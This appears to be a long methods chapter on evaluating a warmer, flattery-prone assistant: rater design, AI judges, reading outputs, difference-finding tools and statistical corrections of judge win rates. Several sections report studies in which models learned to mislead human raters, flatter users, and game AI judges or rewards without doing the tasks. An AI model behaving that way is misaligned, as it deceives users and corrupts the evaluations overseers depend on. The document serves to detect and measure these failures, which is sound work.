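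If the company's raters scored replies one at a time, a sad message might raise the score of any reply to it. Having them compare two replies to the same message removes that influence, though they could still prefer one for other irrelevant reasons. The company can test its raters by including some pairs in which one reply is plainly rude or ignores the message. If the raters don't reject those replies, they are unlikely to detect subtler differences.

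Narayanan tested only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and can't say which panel was right. The panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, on their own, while the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered large disagreements. Fabbri and colleagues' measure of agreement, which also corrects for chance, was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it was 0.41 before the second round and 0.71 after it, so part of their agreement came from the procedure rather than their expertise. Narayanan looked at 13 collections of ratings and found no other that allowed the same summary-by-summary test, but notes that earlier research on machine translation found a similar split between professionals and crowdworkers. When the company reports that an AI judge agrees with people, it should say who those people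 were and how they rated.

### Questions with more than one fair answer

Suppose a reply tells the novelist that her opening "has real energy", and raters must answer yes or no when asked if this is flattery. Some will find both answers reasonable but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a format in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

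Forced choice loses information that extra raters can't restore. If 60% of raters answer yes, perhaps 60% accept only yes and 40% accept only no. Or perhaps 20% accept only yes, and 80% accept both and split evenly between them. Both cases give the same result, but 40% of raters would accept the answer no in the first case and 80% would in the second.

Forcing raters to pick one answer when more than one is reasonable can lead a company to choose the wrong AI judge. If a rater and a judge both find "yes" and "no" reasonable, but the rater tends to pick "no" and the judge "yes", they will seem to disagree. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language-model judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against forced choices could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected by their own method. For toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight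 and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small came first when the ranking allowed for several reasonable answers.

People had given only forced choices for these tasks, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other answers they would have accepted. They varied how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, over a range estimated from the AI judges. The 31% is therefore the worst result under those assumptions, and real losses could be smaller.

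The easiest remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. In a comparison, a clearly defined tie option serves the same purpose. If a company already has forced-choice ratings, it can collect both kinds of answer on a small subset of items. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

The company should also report the AI judge's agreement with human raters separately for pairs on which the raters agreed and pairs on which they split. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns that a single overall correlation can hide a judge's errors.

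### When training makes errors harder to spot

Human approval can mislead even when the raters are careful and the questions are clear. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used small models that are now several generations old. One model was trained to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

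Models trained on human judgments provided the reward for answers to the questions. Programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on such tests. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the model had written a given answer or program before or after training.

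| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy. The trained models had learned to invent more believable evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers and write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

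These experiments didn't involve AI feedback or warmth, and raters with more time might have done better. But an AI labeller may also favour confident or flattering text, as people do, and training on its preferences could then have a similar effect.

To check for this, the company can have editors with no time limit pick out replies from both versions that contain undeserved praise, then measure how often ordinary raters call that praise deserved. If raters accept the new version's flattery more often than the old version's, the flattery has become harder to recognise, and a higher win rate may partly reflect that.

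### Liking a reply now and benefiting later

People may also recognise flattery and like it anyway. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic replies made participants less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced they were in the right. Yet participants rated those replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured participants' intentions, not their later behaviour.

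*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people over repeated conversations. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding models. Mood with the relationship-seeking models then declined slowly, by 0.12 points per session, and there was no lasting benefit to psychological or social health. A rating taken straight after a conversation would have recorded only the improvement in mood.

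Immediate approval and later benefit can coincide. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* found preliminary evidence that the Flourish app improved wellbeing, and many users said it had helped them. But that app offers support based on psychological research, so its results may not apply to a general assistant that has learned to sound warm.

To measure later benefit, the company would have to assign users at random to the old or new version for several weeks and then ask them, for example, whether the advice helped. Each person would experience only one version, so the study would need far more people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who say yes, with 80% power, takes about 1,560 users per version. If the company can't run a study that large, it should report that people preferred the new version's replies, not that it helped them more.

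## Reading the outputs

The win rates show how often judges and raters prefer the new version's replies, but someone has to read the replies to find out what the training changed in them. Reading can also expose a failure that does not appear in the scores at all.

### A high score that didn't survive reading

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of judges for training models: those that score responses immediately and reasoning judges, which write out their thinking first. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.

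They trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The non-reasoning judges led to overoptimization every time. Most of the policies reached the maximum training reward, but their reference scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the largest judge rubrics that the reference judge had written prevented it.

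With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising with the training reward, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The Llama policy trained with the smaller judge also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), both much stronger models. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 of its outputs, they found that it had learned to write text that AI judges overrate, without doing the tasks.

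This run would have looked like a success on a plot of the two scores. The reference judge had supplied no rewards during training, but it wasn't independent, because the training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning. They probably picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that exploited one judge could exploit the other. As evidence, policies trained with reasoning judges that had learned only from its scores earned high training rewards but poor reference scores. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as the reference judge, so it wasn't a fully independent check either.

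Testing the judges beforehand did not predict this failure. Agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the largest non-reasoning judge and 0.86 for the smaller of the two reasoning judges. The other two policies didn't do as well on the benchmark, so it is hard to say how common such failures are. But anyone who had read even five of the Llama policy's outputs would probably have noticed the failure.

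### Which replies to read

Flattery in one reply out of fifty is much harder to find. If a share p of all replies has some fault, the chance that a random sample of n replies contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault in 2% of replies and a sample of 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. However, a reader who comes across one odd compliment may take it for an accident, and might need to see three before suspecting a habit:

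| Share of replies with the fault | Chance of at least one case in 100 | Chance of at least three cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 8% |
| 2% | 87% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% |

If the company finds no cases in a sample of 100 replies, the same formula puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3% would produce no cases only about 5% of the time. In general, the limit for n replies is about 3/n, so it takes 300 replies with no cases to get below 1%. This assumes that the reader recognises every case. A reader who notices only half of them can rule out only rates above about 6% from a sample of 100.

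A random sample can also contain too few replies of the kind that matters. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A random sample of 100 responses would have included only about two or three in the Nerdy style. Evaluators should therefore take separate samples for different situations, such as users sharing creative work and users with bad news.

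The company should also read some replies that it has picked on purpose. The highest-scoring replies show what the training encourages most, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that flaws in a reward are most serious among them. The company's reward model can't compare scores across messages, so the company should look for replies that score furthest above the old version's reply to the same message. Replies on which the reference judge and the human raters disagreed are also useful, because one may have detected something that the other missed. The company can estimate how common a fault is only from the random sample.

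### From notes to named faults

Suppose the company picks 100 messages at random, plus the 30 with the largest reward leads and 30 on which the judge and the raters disagreed. Two replies to each message make 320 replies, or about eleven hours of reading at two minutes each. The company shuffles the replies and removes anything that shows which version wrote them or why they were chosen. The reader still sees the user's message, because they can't check praise without knowing what it refers to.

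On the first pass, the reader has no list of faults. They write down whatever stands out, in plain words and as specifically as they can. "Calls a rough first draft stunning" is more useful than "bad tone". Vague unease is worth noting too, as OpenAI's expert testers had only a sense that something was slightly off before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The reader then groups similar notes, names each group and writes a rule for deciding what belongs in it:

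| Notes | Named fault | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Calls a rough first draft stunning"; "says a routine question is brilliant" | Unsupported praise | Praise that nothing in the user's message justifies. Accurate praise for a specific feature doesn't count. |
| "'That sounds incredibly hard' again"; "same opening as the last few" | Stock phrase | A sentence of sympathy that would fit any unhappy user unchanged |

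Judges and raters could easily miss the second fault. "That sounds incredibly hard" is a good reply to the novelist, and someone comparing two replies has no reason to object to it. It becomes a fault when a third of all replies open that way, and only someone who reads many replies will notice.

Training often gives models stock phrases, as it did with early Constitutional AI models. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) describes one in Tulu-3, an open model that learned to end some answers with "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction for one set of mathematics problems in the training data. Tulu-3 used it mainly for problems that had several parts and mentioned a character, but also for some programming questions. Tulu-3 learned the phrase by imitating examples, not from a judge's rewards, but the case shows how narrow the trigger for a phrase can be.

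Next, a second person applies the rules to 100 of the replies without seeing the first reader's marks. Suppose both find unsupported praise in 14 replies, neither finds it in 78, and each marks 4 that the other doesn't. They agree on 92%, which gives a kappa of about 0.73. If kappa is much lower for stock phrases, perhaps because the readers disagree about "I'm sorry to hear that", they should rewrite the rule, for example as a list of phrases that a program can search for.

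Finally, the readers count each fault in replies to 200 new messages. They can't reuse the first sample for this, because the faults that caught the reader's attention there may be ones that happened to be unusually frequent in it. The results might be:

| Fault | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported praise | 8 of 200 (4%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Stock phrase | 6 of 200 (3%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

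Unsupported praise has risen by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If it had also appeared in half of the 30 replies with the largest reward leads, the company would suspect that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that contain it. The company could test this by deleting the compliments from some replies and scoring them again to see whether the scores consistently fall.

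### Using a model as the second reader

Counting faults by hand is slow, so the company may want a language model to do some of it. Models have generally been better at applying categories than at devising them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a study of medical education transcripts in which GPT-4o applied human-written categories with 96% average agreement and a kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 devised its own categories, 31% matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable.

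Those models are old now, and newer ones seem better at noticing things. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examines how sixty language models respond when a user pushes them. In that paper, a researcher marked 97 passages in 40 transcripts. Three AI readers working independently marked passages that covered 90 of the 97, and they added some categories the researcher hadn't thought of.

The same work gives some evidence that it helps to read transcripts before writing the rules. Six AI readers applied the finished list to 198 other transcripts and matched the researcher's labels with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 when they used rules written before the list existed. But high agreement with one researcher doesn't show that other people would see the same things. Three people who labelled transcripts without consulting one another agreed at only 0.46, on a measure that also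 corrects for chance, while the AI readers agreed with one another at 0.66 on the same transcripts. Discussing and settling the disputed cases raised the human figure to 0.79.

AI readers may also find a fault too often. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model applied several categories more often than human labels had predicted. To find out why, a researcher checked 60 randomly chosen positive cases for each category and found that the model sometimes ignored exclusions written into the definition. If a model flags 120 of the company's replies for unsupported praise, and a person checks a random 60 of those and agrees with 45, about 90 of the 120 flags are probably correct. The person should judge each reply before reading the model's explanation, which could sway them, and should check some unflagged replies for missed cases.

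### Tools that look for differences

Some tools automate the earlier step of noticing what has changed. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired outputs and propose ways in which two models differed, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two cheaper models then judged which output in each pair was friendlier, seeing every pair in both orders. VibeCheck discarded a proposed difference if the judges barely agreed about it or it hardly distinguished the models being compared. It then searched for new differences in the pairs that the differences it kept couldn't explain.

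On votes from Chatbot Arena, the differences VibeCheck found could identify which model wrote a response about 80% of the time. They predicted which response users preferred only about 60% of the time, about as well as a ready-made list of ten common differences. Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human readers, who had listed ten differences between answers by GPT-3.5 and answers by people. VibeCheck found eight of them but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts and that it stuck too literally to the question. Both problems are hard to see from style alone, and so is unsupported praise, so a tool like this might report that the new assistant is more enthusiastic but not that the enthusiasm is undeserved.

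VibeCheck can also give different results each time it runs, so it is important to test its proposals on new data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that includes this test. One model reads 20 pairs of outputs and proposes a difference. Another sees only the proposal and a single new response, and judges which version of the tested model wrote it. The method also corrects for the number of proposals, since testing 135 at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven false findings even if nothing had changed.

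To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personality traits. Their tool identified the trait in every run, using prompts about other subjects. When they compared a model with a version that had been made to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 proposed differences in personality and values passed the test, which suggests that the tool doesn't readily report false differences. The tool also found a side effect that a standard yes-or-no test had missed. After researchers edited ten facts in a model, some about Albania, the model began mentioning Albania and the USSR in unrelated answers.

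A proposal can pass this test even if some of its details are wrong, because it may combine several differences and the judge needs only one real difference to recognise the model. The company should split a proposal like "warmer, wordier and more flattering" into separate faults and have people count each one.

Other tools examine a model's internal activity rather than its descriptions of what it reads. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "asks a clarifying question". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often each feature appears in different models' outputs. In Dunlap's tests, this method used an eighth to a half as many tokens as prompting language models to find the differences.

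*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found the language model and autoencoder approaches about equally accurate on new prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to be narrower. For example, a language model reported that one version of Gemini used more tables, while the autoencoder reported more of the characters that draw them. A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%. But both approaches missed that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to the test prompts.

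The company could also examine the reward itself. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept a model's weights fixed and had another model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn a higher reward. In one test, the reward favoured agreeing with false beliefs, but only for users who trusted AI. The rewritten instructions spelled out that strategy, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. If the company tried this and the rewritten instructions included "praise the user's writing", it would know to look for such praise in the replies. Most of these experiments explicitly asked the rewriting model to search for loopholes, and the loopholes were simple, so subtler faults might not show up as clearly.

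### What the safeguards can't fix

One objection to reading the outputs is that people find what they expect and remember the examples that suit them. Someone who dislikes the new version could read all 320 replies and quote the five worst. The procedure deals with much of this problem. Random sampling limits the choice of examples, a written rule and a second reader keep one person's taste from deciding the result, and the count on new replies could show that a suspected fault is no more common than before. The company should report every fault it counted, including those that didn't increase, because if it counts twenty, one may appear to have changed by chance.

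Readers, like raters, may still guess which replies come from the warmer assistant, and two readers who agree may both have missed the same problem. Two editors, for example, might agree about every compliment on the novelist's page and both overlook advice that a counsellor would find harmful. Choosing readers with different backgrounds reduces this risk, though they will probably agree less often. Han and colleagues had three of their four raters judge each of 60 items, so each person read only 45. The company could similarly divide the work among more than two readers.

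Readers can find only the faults that the sampled messages bring out. If flattery appears only in the tenth turn of a conversation, reading replies to single messages won't reveal it. Automated searches can help by looking for messages that provoke unusual behaviour. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used such techniques to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour that are otherwise hard to find. A search like this can show that a fault exists, but not how often users will meet it, because the messages are chosen to provoke faults.

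The number of faults also doesn't show how much they matter. Unsupported praise in 18% of replies may be acceptable if far more users now feel that the assistant has listened to them, or it may be reason enough not to release the new version. The company should decide how much unsupported praise it will accept before it sees the counts.

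## Combining AI scores and human ratings in one estimate

Statistical methods can combine many biased AI verdicts with a smaller number of human ratings, which are closer to what the company wants to know. For a small random sample of messages, called the calibration set, both people and the AI judge compare the replies. The company then uses the judge's errors on that set to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger sample.

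To evaluate the version from step 200, the company collects 2,300 fresh messages and picks 300 of them at random for calibration. One person, recruited and instructed as in the human rating study, compares the two replies to each of the 300. The reference judge compares the replies to all 2,300. On the 2,000 messages that people don't rate, it prefers the new version's reply 66% of the time. (To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that there are no ties.)

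The usual formula gives this win rate a 95% confidence interval of 63.9% to 68.1%. The interval accounts for chance in which messages were chosen, but not for the judge's mistakes. With more messages, it would narrow around 66% whether or not people agree with the judge.

### Correcting the judge's win rate

On the 300 calibration messages, the results are:

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
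|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new | 158 | 28 | 186 |
| Person prefers old | 40 | 74 | 114 |
| Total | 198 | 102 | 300 |

Sensitivity (q1) is how often the judge prefers the new reply when the person does, here 158/186, or 0.85. Specificity (q0) is how often the judge prefers the old reply when the person does, here 74/114, or 0.65. The judge therefore misses 15% of the new version's real wins and counts 35% of its real losses as wins.

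Let θ be the new version's win rate among people. The judge can prefer the new reply either because it agrees with a person who likes the new one or because it disagrees with a person who likes the old one. Its own win rate, p, is therefore

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the warm assistant, the corrected estimate is (0.66 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.31/0.50 = 62%. The uncorrected interval began at 63.9%, so it did not include this estimate.

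Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the company's judge, the raw win rate is too high when the true rate is below 70% and too low when the true rate is above 70%.

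The bias does the most damage when the two versions are equally good. If people had no overall preference, this judge would still give the new version a win rate of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 60%. With 2,000 pairs, that would be overwhelming evidence of an improvement by a standard significance test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives of this kind. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, so reporting high agreement doesn't make such a test safe.

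The corrected win rate has a serious drawback of its own, which is its margin of error. If n is the number of pairs that only the judge compared, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of calibration pairs in which people preferred the new and the old reply, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The terms in the square brackets come from the limited number of AI verdicts and from uncertainty about the judge's two error rates. The division at the end magnifies all of them. Here q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.5, so the margin of error doubles to about 10 points either way. The 300 human ratings alone also give a win rate of 62% (186 out of 300), with a margin of only 5.5 points. The company has removed the judge's bias, but it would have had a more precise estimate if it had used only the human ratings.

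### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, makes better use of the same data. It doesn't need the two error rates separately, only the judge's average error on the calibration set:

estimate = judge's win rate on the large set − (judge's win rate on the calibration set − people's win rate on the calibration set)

The judge preferred the new version in 66% of the calibration pairs and people did in 62%, so the average error is 4 points and the estimate is 66 − 4, or 62%. With m calibration pairs, its variance is

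p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's error)/m

The error on a pair is 1 if the judge wrongly prefers the new reply, −1 if it wrongly prefers the old one and 0 if it is right. The judge is wrong on 0.62 × 0.15 + 0.38 × 0.35 of the pairs, or 22.6%. The variance is this share minus the square of the average error, 0.226 − 0.04², or 0.224. The margin is 5.7 points, which is much smaller than 10 but slightly larger than the margin from the human ratings alone.

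The trouble is that this plain version relies too heavily on a mediocre judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, to control how much the AI verdicts count. The estimate can then be written as

people's win rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the calibration set)

With λ at 1, this is the plain estimate, and with λ at 0 it uses only the human ratings. Suppose the judge had preferred the new version in only 63% of the calibration pairs, compared with 66% of the large set. That would suggest that the 300 messages were slightly unfavourable to the new version, so the human win rate of 62% was probably a little low. The plain estimate would raise it by the full 3 points. But part of that gap comes from the judge's mistakes, so a smaller adjustment is better on average.

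The best weight depends on how closely the judge's picks follow people's:

λ = covariance of the judge's and people's picks / [(1 + m/n) × variance of the judge's picks]

The covariance is θ(1 − θ)(q0 + q1 − 1), or 0.118, and the variance of the judge's picks is p(1 − p), or 0.224. With m/n at 0.15, λ is 0.46, so a 3-point gap would move the estimate by about 1.4 points. The variance of the weighted estimate is

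[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − r²/(1 + m/n)]

where r is the correlation between the judge's picks and people's. The left-hand bracket is the variance with the human ratings alone, and the right-hand one is the reduction that the judge makes possible. For the company, r² is 0.26 and the margin falls to 4.8 points.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts, uncorrected | 66% | 2.1, around a biased figure |
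| Corrected win rate | 62% | 10.1 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 62% | 5.7 |
| Human ratings alone | 62% | 5.5 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 62% | 4.8 |

Getting a margin of 4.8 points with human ratings alone would take about 390 of them, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 90 extra human ratings.

The three corrections rank in this order beyond this example too. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, the plain prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the corrected win rate unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that when each verdict is a pick between two replies, no standard method can do better than the prediction-powered estimate with the best weight.

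Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set and GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The uncorrected 90% intervals were unreliable, and for some combinations of judge and models they never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The weighted estimate's intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should. They were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain version. The corrected win rate's intervals averaged 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to be of almost any use to a company.

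Even in the best of these results, the AI verdicts seem to have added nothing. A tenth of the votes was only 41 to 49 per comparison, and by the usual formula that many human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because q0 + q1 was as low as 1.14 for some combinations, and a judge that guesses at random scores 1.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

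No quantity of AI verdicts can make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled items, an unbiased method can stretch a set of human labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − r²)

For the company's judge, the limit is 1.36, so the company's 300 human ratings can never be worth more than about 407. With the judge's first 2,000 verdicts, they are worth about 390, and another 18,000 verdicts would add only about 15.

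Dorner and colleagues are best known for a simpler limit, summed up in their paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". If the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the tested model succeeds, r² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the value of the labels. This condition suits tests where the newest model is better at the task than its judge. It doesn't hold for the warm assistant, because the judge agrees with people on 77% of pairs and the new version wins only 62%. The general formula still applies, and here it sets the stricter limit.

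In the experiments, AI judges usually less than doubled the value of the labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks rated by experts, GPT-4 came close to doubling the value of the labels for some models but never reached it.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If people prefer the new version in 90% of pairs and a judge picks it in a random 90%, the two agree on 82% of pairs and the judge's average error is zero. But r² is also zero, because the judge's picks contain no information about which replies people like. The company should therefore report r², sensitivity and specificity alongside the rate of agreement.

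Disagreement among people also limits the saving. Each calibration pair has one rater, and even an ideal judge can't predict that rater's personal taste. If the correlation between two people's answers about the same pair is 0.3, the figure used earlier to plan the human study, only 30% of the variation in one person's picks comes from the replies. No judge could then have an r² above 0.3, so the saving couldn't exceed a factor of 1.43. A judge with an r² of 0.26 is already close to that limit, and the company would gain little by looking for a better one. A good judge can save more where people agree more, as they might on whether a reply answers the user's question.

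One modest way to get more from the same ratings is to record the judge's uncertainty, for example by counting half a win when its pick reverses between the two orders. The prediction-powered estimate can use halves and probabilities, but the corrected win rate in the form above requires a definite pick. When Dorner and colleagues used a judge's probabilities on MMLU instead of its single answer, the saving rose consistently but stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

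The other approach is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the win rate and both of the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This keeps a few odd labels from pulling the estimate far off. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to roughly 30% lower when Shen and colleagues also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

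Whether adding AI scores to human ratings is worthwhile depends on prices. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the top four results from a product search were relevant, using 30 searches labelled by humans and 60,000 judged by an AI model. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labelling 18 more searches would have, and cost $946. Using Claude 3 Haiku instead was equivalent to labelling about 10 more searches and cost $79. Divekar also found that 3,000 AI-judged searches were almost as good as 60,000, which would reduce the cost of using Sonnet to about $47.

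As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The company's judge falls in between. Its 2,000 verdicts are worth having if they cost less than 90 human ratings, but they won't change the conclusion, since the win rate is clearly above 50% based on the human ratings alone.

Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their weighted estimate as essentially never worse than human labels alone. But the company has to estimate the best weight from those same labels, and with very few of them the weight may be badly wrong.

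### When training makes the calibration stale

All of these corrections assume that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the large set as on the calibration set. That is reasonable when the company draws both at random from the same messages and the same version of the assistant, but much less so if it reuses the calibration set after training the assistant further.

Suppose the company resumes training from step 200 and, to save money, corrects the judge's new verdicts with its old 300 ratings. This time the policy learns to give replies that the judge likes and people don't. Sensitivity stays at 0.85, but specificity falls from 0.65 to 0.40. The new version's true win rate among people is now 50%, which means that the warmth training has achieved nothing overall. The judge nevertheless reports

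0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 72.5%

Using the old error rates, the corrected win rate is (0.725 + 0.65 − 1)/0.5, or 75%. The company would conclude that its assistant had improved a great deal since step 200, although it had become worse. The correction adds to the judge's error because the formula assumes that the judge still understates win rates this high, and so adjusts the score upward.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the replies it compares, so training can change both even if the judge's model and prompt stay the same. Suppose that when people prefer the old reply, the judge agrees with them 70% of the time if the new reply contains no flattery and 20% of the time if it does. If 10% of the new replies in these pairs flatter the user, the judge's overall specificity is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65. If 60% do, it is 0.40.

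Ordinary product changes can also shift a judge's error rates, but training against a judge lowers its specificity in particular, because it makes the replies that the judge overrates more common. A reference judge's specificity should fall less, but it will still fall if the judge shares some of the training judge's weaknesses.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* shows how large the effect can be. The policies were learning grade-school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are wrong. Before training, Wang fitted each judge's scores to the policies' correct and incorrect answers and set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones. At that threshold, the judges initially accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers. By steps 101 to 150, they accepted 47% to 99%. The best judge's specificity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, and the worst judge's ended at about 0.01. Many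 of the wrong answers were fluent and almost right. In one that the strongest judge accepted, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Calibration doesn't always fail so badly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that a mathematical answer was correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept it fixed while a much smaller policy trained on its verdicts for 100 steps. On the policy's 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual rates of correct answers by 7.4 points on average, about half the error of the same underlying model read in the ordinary way. There was no sign of reward hacking, and the policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically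 the same as with rewards from the answer key.

However, when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The shorter training probably doesn't explain the better result on ordinary problems, since in all 12 of Wang's pairings of judge and policy, the judge was already accepting many more wrong answers by about step 50. A much stronger judge and a KL penalty may have helped. In both cases, the researchers could check whether the judge stayed calibrated because they had an answer key. The company has no answer key for warmth, so it can check only by asking people again.

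### The claim that one correction is robust

Lee and colleagues recommend the corrected win rate, even though it has a wider margin than the alternatives, because it was the only correction they compared that stayed unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different true win rates. In their simulation, the true win rate was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The corrected win rate remained accurate across that range, but the prediction-powered estimate did not.

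Their claim is correct, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. They justify this assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. But the flattery example shows that the same judge and prompt can have different error rates on different replies.

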